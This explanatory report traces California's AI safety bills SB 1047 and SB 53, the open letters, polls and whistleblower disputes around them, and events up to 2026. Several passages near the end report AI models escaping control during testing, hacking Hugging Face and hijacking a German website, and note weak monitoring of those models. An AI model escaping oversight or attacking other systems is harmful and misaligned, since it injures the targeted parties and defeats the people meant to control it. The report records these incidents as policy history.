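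Lab employees published their statement supporting the bill last, on 9 September, when the bill was already on Newsom's desk. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reports around 120 signatories, and Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113. Two former OpenAI employees had sent their own letter in August. Opponents collected signatures through an online form on a website called *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities launched by IBM and Meta, also asked for a veto.

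| Date in 2024 | Letter | Who signed | Request or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Y Combinator | More than 130 startup founders | Vague language could "kill California tech" |
| Early summer | R Street, first letter | Organisations and individuals | Change the bill substantially or withdraw it |
| 6 August | Li's article | Li alone | Work with her on a different law |
| 7 August | Four professors | Bengio, Hinton, Lawrence Lessig, Russell | Support the bill |
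| Early August | Academics' statement | Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and students | Oppose the bill |
| 27 August | R Street, second letter | A coalition from "across the ideological spectrum" | Veto |
| 9 September | Lab employees | 113 to about 120 current and former staff | Support the bill |
| By mid-September | *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* | 228 entries, mostly founders, engineers and investors | Veto |
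| Before the veto | AI Alliance | The organisation as a whole | Veto |

An organisation's signature can hide disagreement among its members. Berkeley is a founding member of the AI Alliance, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, signed the letter in favour of the bill. The first three names on the veto website are Berkeley colleagues of his.

### Open-source models and academic research

Li's best argument was that a law that discourages companies from releasing models would hurt academics even if it never applied to a university. Universities can't afford to train frontier models, so their researchers study models that companies such as Meta release. She expected fewer releases because the bill held the original developer responsible for other people's misuse and required a "kill switch", which would make programmers fear that somebody might delete the software they had built on.

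The second reason was out of date because the Assembly privacy committee had already limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in an open reply to Li. Bengio (2024) added in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that this exception existed to let open-source developers comply.

Her point about misuse was harder to answer. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley said that developers who release their code cannot track how others change it. Anyone with the model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. The four professors replied that the bill did not impose strict liability, which would make companies liable for a catastrophe even if they had been careful. But it is unclear what reasonable care would involve for a developer who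 cannot control a model after releasing it.

Wiener's August amendments helped open-source developers a little. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reports that he presented the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a response to the open-source community. But removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have been responsible for the kind of change that open-source developers feared most.

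Bengio accepted that compliance "will not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He thought the burden was justified because nobody can recall an open model after its release, and he cited one that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its developer's terms. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley, who signed the veto letter, replied in effect that AI safety research itself needs open models. Both men expected the law to deter some releases, but they disagreed about whether those releases would do more harm than good. This was hard to settle because nobody had built the models yet.

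Supporters also pointed out, correctly, that no university was spending $100 million on a training run, but this did not address the worry about access to other people's models. Li also objected that academic models would cross the threshold if governments funded university research as generously as she wanted. Supporters could fairly have answered that a university with $100 million to spend on one model could also afford to test it.

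The R Street coalition made a different objection to the threshold. The cost of computing falls quickly, so a company might train a regulated model, and six months later a rival might train an equally capable one for less than $100 million and have no duties under the bill. This is a good objection to a fixed threshold, but it weakens the coalition's other claim, that the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI "near today's frontier". If costs fall that fast, models as capable as today's best will soon be cheap enough to train that anyone can release them without restriction.

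The academics' statement also called forecasting AI risks "unscientific". Bengio and colleagues conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain but considered them probable enough to justify testing. If the dangers were science fiction, they argued, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That argument works for liability, since companies would pay nothing if no disaster happened, but they would have had to pay for tests and audits either way. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who also signed the veto letter, warned that companies unsure what a court would consider reasonable would copy one another's precautions and stop trying new ones.

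### What followed the letters

CalChamber summarised Li's article at length for its members three days after Fortune published it. The journalist Garrison Lovely notes in *With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy* that Pelosi and a group of House Democrats both cited the article prominently in opposing the bill, and that neither they nor Fortune mentioned Li's startup. They cited it even though it was wrong about the kill switch. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, misrepresentations of the bill's text influenced its final amendments.

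Bengio's reply to Li was less independent. According to a note beneath the article, Wiener's office facilitated it. The article is therefore evidence that a senator recruited a scientist to defend his bill, not evidence of outside pressure on the senator.

Wiener published his amendments on the same day as Bengio's article, nine days after Li's. The letters of early August may have strengthened the case for change, but Anthropic had asked for many of the same changes in July. Opponents kept sending letters after the amendments. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the coalition acknowledged that supporters had accepted amendments in good faith, but objected that the bill still regulated the development of models.

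Almost every letter against the bill raised open-source AI, yet Newsom (2024) did not mention it in his veto message. The message does share a phrase with Zoe Lofgren's letter of 7 August, which, as CalChamber reported it, supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same seven words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. The match suggests that someone in his office had seen the letter or a summary of it, although both writers may have taken the phrase from another source. At most, it shows that Newsom's staff read a politician's letter, not that a researcher persuaded him.

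The lab employees asked Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it 20 days after their statement. If they had written in July, they might also have influenced the text, but by September he could only sign or reject the bill.

### Staff who signed against their employers

Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that 37 of the signatories worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The true number may be higher because some people signed anonymously. Many of the others had left their companies or worked for one friendlier to the bill. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed after his chief executive told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI also signed.

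The 15 people at OpenAI who signed were contradicting a letter that the company's chief strategy officer had sent less than three weeks earlier. People who take a risk to say something usually believe it, so these signatures are strong evidence of sincere concern. Olah's signature is weaker evidence, although he may have been just as worried.

The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm. Their first-hand experience with frontier models made them better judges of feasibility than legislators, but it gave them no comparable expertise on whether California should enforce the tests.

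The veto website lists one employee of OpenAI, one of Google and three of Meta. It also lists Yann LeCun, who signed as a professor at New York University although he was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. The 15 to 1 ratio of OpenAI signatories on the two lists does not measure support for the bill among the company's staff, because the employees' statement was specifically for people who worked or had worked at AI labs, whereas the website invited everyone to sign. The website's organisers do not seem to have checked the names closely, since four people appear twice among the 228 entries. Nine entries come from a single startup called Kindo.

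### Pacing the Frontier

Two years later, lab employees could sign a letter that their employers agreed with. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped and hacked another company. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It passed 1,200 within a day (Fortune, 2026) and had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it.

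The signatories warned that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

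The letter did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet, so the headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated it. It also asked nothing of any state, although a California bill later adopted the word "pacing".

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to questions. Most signatories at OpenAI and Anthropic therefore risked much less than OpenAI's 15 signatories had in 2024, and some people at Anthropic may have signed out of loyalty. Still, a copy of the launch list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have feared their managers or simply disliked publicity.

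Company support makes the signatures weaker evidence of what the signers privately believe, but it probably makes the letter more persuasive in Washington. Officials can expect employers to oppose a request from dissenting employees, whereas two of the leading companies had already publicly agreed to this one.

The letter's wording had to be vague to attract such broad support. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was worth accepting to get so many important signatories. The signatories' comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while a colleague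 who also signed explicitly opposed stopping. Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047 in 2024 and later joined OpenAI, signed because he wanted a plan for slowing AI development in case that became necessary.

### What share of the staff signed

Mowshowitz reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures on the evening of the launch by the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each company:

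| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These figures are rough. The share for Google DeepMind is probably too high because the 199 signatories came from all of Google, including at least one security officer in its cloud business. Anthropic's signatories included a recruiter and an account executive, so its share covers more than researchers.

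The table shows how many employees signed the letter, which isn't enough to work out how many agreed with it. The share who signed is the share who agreed multiplied by the fraction of those people who signed. If half of OpenAI's staff agreed and one in 15 of them signed, the list would have about 350 names. It would be the same length if only 5 per cent agreed but two thirds of them signed.

Comparing companies does not solve this. Anthropic's share was three times OpenAI's, which could be because its staff were more worried, because its chief executive had signed, or because the organisers knew more people there.

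A poll of 350 randomly chosen OpenAI employees, if all of them had answered, would probably have been within about five percentage points of the truth. Because the 350 signers volunteered, their signatures show only that at least that many people were willing to sign. Even a minimum can be useful, as in 2024, when 37 signatures were enough to show that the companies opposing SB 1047 did not speak for all their staff.

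The growth from about 120 names in 2024 to 1,134 in 2026 doesn't show that concern grew almost tenfold, because by 2026 the request was milder, signing was safer and the companies were larger. The share of OpenAI employees who signed did rise. The 15 who signed in 2024 were less than 1.5 per cent of its staff, which already numbered well over a thousand.

### Surveys of researchers and voters

A survey can be more informative than a letter because it also records the answers of people who disagree. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether AI should progress faster or slower, but most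 thought that research on reducing its risks deserved higher priority.

So neither the professors who signed for SB 1047 nor their opponents were a fringe. A legislator who heard only from Bengio or only from Li would have had a misleading picture of the field. But only about 15 per cent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part in the survey, and believing in a risk does not necessarily mean supporting a particular state bill.

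Both sides also polled voters about SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute (2024), which favours regulation, ran several surveys. It wrote the questions for another, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, with Dean Ball. Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor of the bill, commissioned the poll reported in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which also mentions earlier work by David Binder Research, apparently the *California Likely Voter Survey*. In *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (2024), the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect criticised an industry poll.

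| Poll in 2024 | Respondents | What the question told them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 Californians | Developers must take safety precautions; opponents call this fear-mongering and red tape | 59% for, 20% against |
| Economic Security Project Action, September | 1,136 voters nationwide | Companies must test for harms such as biological weapons and power cuts; no argument against | 80% for |
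| David Binder Research | Likely voters in California | A proposal for AI safety rules | 77% for |
| Industry poll, August | Likely voters in California | Small startups could pay tens of millions in fines; companies might leave the state | 28% for, 46% against |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, August | Voters in California | Arguments from supporters and opponents | More than 60% for |

The institute's July poll had a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points, so chance alone can't explain the 31-point gap between its result and the industry's. The wording probably explains most of it. The industry's question described startups being fined for not obeying "orders from state bureaucrats". Wiener called this a push poll, a poll designed to change opinions under the pretence of measuring them, and said the question described a bill nobody had written. He was largely right, since the bill covered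 only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The sponsor's question was also one-sided, though it described the bill more accurately.

The joint poll with Ball deserves the most weight because a critic of the bill helped word it. It suggests that most Californians liked the idea of SB 1047 even after hearing the case against it. But many of them had probably never heard of the bill before, and an opinion formed during a survey is unlikely to decide anyone's vote. The industry poll also asked a fairer question, whether the federal government or the states should handle AI safety, and 51 per cent preferred the federal government and 25 per cent the states.

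After the veto, the sponsors overstated what their polling showed. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition, alongside the unions and the lab employees. But people who support a bill in a poll haven't necessarily joined the campaign for it. The more than 4,000 people who called the governor's office in September, by the sponsors' count, were better evidence of active support.

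The founders and trade associations that opposed SB 1047 often claimed to speak for the technology industry. The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that 64 per cent of respondents who worked in the industry supported the bill and 17 per cent opposed it. If about a hundred of the 1,000 respondents worked in technology, the margin of error for them would be around ten points, too small to explain a 47-point lead. But most technology workers do not build frontier models, so the result is little evidence of opinion within the labs.

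Lab employees were partly making forecasts in their letters. In the 2024 statement, they warned about what models "may soon" make possible, and in the 2026 letter, they warned about the automation of research. Employees may make better forecasts than other people because they see new models before the public does. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI lab.

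## Whistleblowers and the clauses written to protect them

Lab employees' contracts can stop them from telling anyone what they see at work. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in September 2024 that people leaving OpenAI lost all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. The San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom, quotes his testimony in its investigation of California's whistleblower rules.

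The employees had already earned the vested equity, which could be worth millions of dollars. After Vox published the terms in spring 2024, OpenAI said it had removed them. LAist reports that a group of former employees still asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements. This is one of the best-established whistleblower claims in the debate, because OpenAI confirmed it by dropping the terms.

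### The Right to Warn statement

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a statement on the problem. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that companies know much more than governments about the dangers of their models and have financial reasons not to share it. Employees could hold the companies to account, but ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

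1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. Current and former employees will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They may also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

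The fourth principle goes furthest. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders defines confidential information as anything a company has not made public, including internal discussions. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still worked there withheld their names. This fits the signatories' claim that staff feared retaliation. The statement addressed the whole industry, but it is mainly evidence about one company.

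### How SB 1047 took up the complaint

The signatories wrote to companies, but California's legislators responded first. SB 1047 already gave whistleblowers some protection, and later that June the Assembly privacy committee recommended expanding it. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she helped add the protections because insiders had reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements.

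Section 22607 of California's *SB 1047* would have let employees report an unreasonable risk of critical harm "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The evidence of influence is better here than for most of the letters about SB 1047, because the signatories had already complained about ordinary whistleblower law, the new text directly addressed their complaint, and a legislator who worked on the text gave the insiders' situation as her reason. Vox's report might have been enough without the statement, but it also depended on insiders.

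The change met little resistance. According to LAist, Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their long letters to legislators.

### Kokotajlo and Saunders answer OpenAI

On 22 August 2024, the day after OpenAI came out against SB 1047, Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely, and that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by its opposition.

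The two men wrote in the letter that OpenAI had broken its own safety procedures when it deployed GPT-4 in India, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. Kokotajlo told the news outlet CalMatters that he had witnessed the violation in India in 2022, when Microsoft gave an OpenAI model to a few thousand users without approval. It would have been very hard for an outsider to discover this.

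The rest was political argument. The authors said that Congress was unlikely to act and that the bill mostly required what OpenAI had already promised to do voluntarily. They called the fear of an exodus from California contrived, because OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not left. These were reasonable points, but legislators could check them without help from former employees.

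An OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with how the letter described its position, and referred to OpenAI's argument that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

Kokotajlo believed that SB 1047 would have prevented the Indian deployment or led an employee to report it promptly, but this is doubtful. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the duty to follow a safety protocol probably would not have applied to the model. A limited release of GPT-4 also posed little risk of mass casualties.

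The two men had also lowered their demands. In June they wanted the right to go public, but in August they praised the bill, which protected only disclosures to government officials. They had probably decided to support the best clause available, since Kokotajlo told CalMatters that the bill was a step in the right direction but not enough.

### What survived in SB 53

Newsom did not criticise the whistleblower clause in his veto message, and Wiener included a new one in SB 53. While Wiener was working on that bill, the legal research group LawAI commented on a draft of the expert report that Newsom had commissioned. In *Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), LawAI pointed out that California already protected employees who reported violations of the law. A new clause would be redundant unless it also covered, for example, "substantial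 and specific dangers to public health or safety".

The final law covers a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". This wording is close to LawAI's, but New York's whistleblower law already contained almost the same phrase, so Wiener's office may not have taken it from LawAI.

The table compares the four requests with the two Californian texts.

| Request in June 2024 | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
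|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism, no loss of vested equity | Narrowed: contracts could not prevent reports to two state officials | Narrowed: contracts may not prevent protected reports to officials or superiors |
| Anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Partly taken up: anonymous channel inside the company, open to contractors | Partly taken up: anonymous channel inside the largest companies, for certain employees |
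| Freedom to raise concerns with the public | Dropped, but officials could publish a complaint | Dropped |
| Protection for publishing confidential information as a last resort | Dropped | Dropped |

Neither text mentions equity in its ban on retaliation, although a court might well treat the loss of vested shares as retaliation for a protected report. The texts also don't mention former employees, and eight of the thirteen signatories had already left their companies.

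SB 1047 would have let the attorney general or the labour commissioner publish a redacted complaint if doing so served the public interest. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, but the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency.

### How the protection works

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) added Chapter 5.1 to the Labor Code. The chapter protects "covered employees", who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) if the theft causes harm, and a loss of control that injures someone. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that nobody yet knows how many people this covers. A court could include everyone who works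 on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks.

Other employees have weaker protection. California's general whistleblower law protects them when they report a violation of any law, including SB 53, so they can tell the authorities that a company has lied about its safety framework or failed to follow it. SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only when a covered employee makes them.

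To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The employee does not have to prove any of this, but LawAI worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will deter people from coming forward.

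Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not protect employees who go to the press, and it is unclear whether members of Congress count as a federal authority. Employees' reports of catastrophic risk go to a different office from companies' incident reports, which go to the Office of Emergency Services.

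Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses quarterly with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. Employees can use this channel if they report in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. If managers worked out who had sent an honest but poorly supported report, SB 53 might not protect the sender. LawAI notes that companies are not explicitly barred from trying to identify the sender.

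An employee who is dismissed or otherwise punished for making a report can sue. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order a temporary stop to the retaliation, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

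California's labour commissioner can impose only small fines, up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of $500 million. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law does not specify back pay or damages, so employees may have to fight in court over what they can recover. LawAI thinks an employee who wins in court would be entitled to damages. Luskin prefers a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, which would also cover independent contractors and require only a good-faith report of a possible danger.

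### The amendments of September 2025

SB 53 originally protected far more people. According to the Public Press, early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, and the clause was narrowed between 2 and 5 September 2025, about a week before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

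It is less clear which opponents succeeded. The Public Press obtained letters in which critics objected strongly to the whistleblower protections, but the Senate Rules Committee released no direct communications with Wiener's office. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the changes. His staff acknowledged that he had talked with TechNet, a technology trade association, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Neither statement connects TechNet or Anthropic to the whistleblower clause specifically.

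Outside evaluators, who test models for the labs, also lost their protection. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch warn that a lab can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from reporting a catastrophic risk to a regulator. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the final text. He told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, and that the labs had serious concerns about trade secrets. Another reason for a narrow clause, according to LawAI, is that the people responsible for handling serious incidents are probably best placed to judge the risks.

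That is a fair reason to exclude an accountant, but a poor one to exclude contractors, whom frontier companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, criticised the narrower scope. The sponsors may have had to accept it to get the bill signed, but no public document shows that Newsom or the companies made it a condition.

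Wiener called the law a "very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways had protected such reports for years and also covered contractors.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, so the newsroom's other main criticism, that the law protects them only after harm has occurred, is wrong. The newsroom seems to have confused the dangers an employee may report with the definition of a critical safety incident, which usually requires actual harm. That definition helps determine which employees are covered and which incidents a company must report. Wiener was right when he told a reporter he thought the protection applied "before or after" harm.

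The Public Press also misread a line about falling share prices as a limit on what whistleblowers can recover. The line means that a drop in share prices does not count towards the billion dollars of damage.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

SB 53 protects employees, but outside critics can also face pressure from AI companies. In October 2025, shortly after Newsom signed the law, Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said the company had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and that he had kept quiet to avoid distracting from the bill.

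The subpoena came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a competitor, to stop OpenAI from converting into a more conventional business. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on X that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, so OpenAI wanted to know who funded Encode and whether it was working with a competitor. Kwon said that subpoenas were a routine part of litigation and that the company had not opposed SB 53.

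This explains why OpenAI asked about Encode's funding, but not why it wanted Calvin's messages with legislators or why it also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had not joined Musk's case. OpenAI may have suspected that Musk was behind several of its critics, but its lawyers asked for much more than they needed to find out.

The subpoenas had no visible effect on SB 53, which passed with Encode as a sponsor. They may have affected insiders more. After Calvin's account, an OpenAI employee thinking of talking to a nonprofit had to consider that the company might later demand the messages.

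Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas on X, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He wrote that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". More than a year after OpenAI had dropped its exit terms, a senior employee still thought public criticism might put his career at risk, though his post does not show how many colleagues agreed with him. SB 53 would not have protected the post even if the law had been in force, because it does not cover statements to the public.

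### Warnings and dismissals in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no employee is publicly known to have used its whistleblower clause that year. Someone may have used it privately, since reports are confidential and the attorney general's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The best-known accusation that a company had broken the law came from an outside group. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control.

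Employees may also doubt that reporting to the state is worth the risk. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people responded, and employees who answer a whistleblower charity's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues.

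Insiders still raised concerns in other ways. In late October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about warnings that came months before its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises their letter, which drew on reporting by The New York Times. According to the letter, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and the executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

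Outsiders rarely learn this kind of fact without an insider. The public heard the account secondhand, but later evidence supports the employees' concern. On the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring might therefore have given the company time to intervene.

SB 53 might not have protected the two employees. They had gone to the right people, but they would also have needed reasonable cause to believe either that poor monitoring could lead to a catastrophe large enough to meet the law's definition or that OpenAI was violating the law, for example by ignoring its own safety framework. The second would probably have been easier to show.

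Other accounts that summer contained less detail. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned" about the new GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than earlier models. It also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had kept quiet for weeks about another incident, in which the company's agents had hijacked a German website.

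On 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all" (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). A senior colleague publicly agreed.

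Coxon was describing what many people in the industry believed, and two people's word is poor evidence of a widespread belief. The two OpenAI employees had described a specific monitoring failure, which could be real even if none of their colleagues had noticed it. Politicians and campaigners do not always distinguish between these two kinds of claim. A week after Coxon resigned, a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the Senate that a strong response was needed because of "multiple whistleblower accounts", but did not describe any of them.

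An official investigation can show how common a problem is. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from his November lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes current and former employees on the danger of losing control of AI. But the figure for past failures came from the company, which Bonta says admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No single employee is likely to have known about all of these failures.

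Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information and of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Huo (2026) reports the researchers' claim that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety.

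OpenAI reportedly acted after checking their personal phones. According to Constantin, the company discovered that Signal was automatically deleting their messages with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research at the time. That setting shows they wanted privacy but doesn't show they leaked anything. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) defends the researchers. It points out that Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch and his co-authors advocate for whistleblowers, and OpenAI has not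 published evidence that would let outsiders judge between the two accounts.

SB 53 may not help the researchers even if they are right. It protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not conversations with a group like Redwood Research. In 2024, the Right to Warn signatories asked for a protected channel to an independent organisation, but neither of Wiener's bills provided one.

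## The expert report that followed the veto, and the 2025 law

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three people to advise him on what California should do instead: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, exactly a year after the veto.

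No other state official in this debate asked local researchers for advice so openly. The dates also let readers compare the bill before and after the researchers gave their advice.

### The working group and its draft

Newsom wanted workable guardrails for generative AI. The three leaders focused on frontier models and left out AI's effects on jobs and the environment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also does not argue for or against any particular bill.

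The report lists 23 contributors, none of whom worked at an AI lab. Fourteen worked at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at Carnegie. Li had opposed SB 1047, and Joseph Gonzalez, one of the senior advisers, had signed the letter asking for a veto. But the group sent its draft to people who had supported the bill, including Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, and to Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI.

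The group then invited comments from anyone and received more than 60. Universities, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The AI Alliance, which had opposed SB 1047, published its comments as *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The group summarised the comments without naming the senders, so readers can rarely trace a change in the report to a particular person or company.

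Some commenters doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI. Others thought it unfair to compare AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, because AI companies already published safety information voluntarily. In the final report, the group strengthened its criticism of thresholds that rely only on computing power. It also acknowledged that requiring disclosure could raise First Amendment problems and added several paragraphs on new evidence of risk.

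### What counted as evidence

In his veto message, Newsom had objected to rules without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Many opponents of SB 1047 had also wanted evidence of harm before the state acted. The working group accepted a broader range of evidence, including historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial tests. It pointed out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause great harm without watching one explode.

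This was a substantial concession to the bill's supporters from a group co-led by one of the bill's best-known opponents. The group did not say how likely a catastrophe was. It relied on an international scientific report, led by Bengio, whose 96 experts disagreed about the likelihood. Bengio's team described an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may turn out to be useless, but waiting for proof may leave no time to act.

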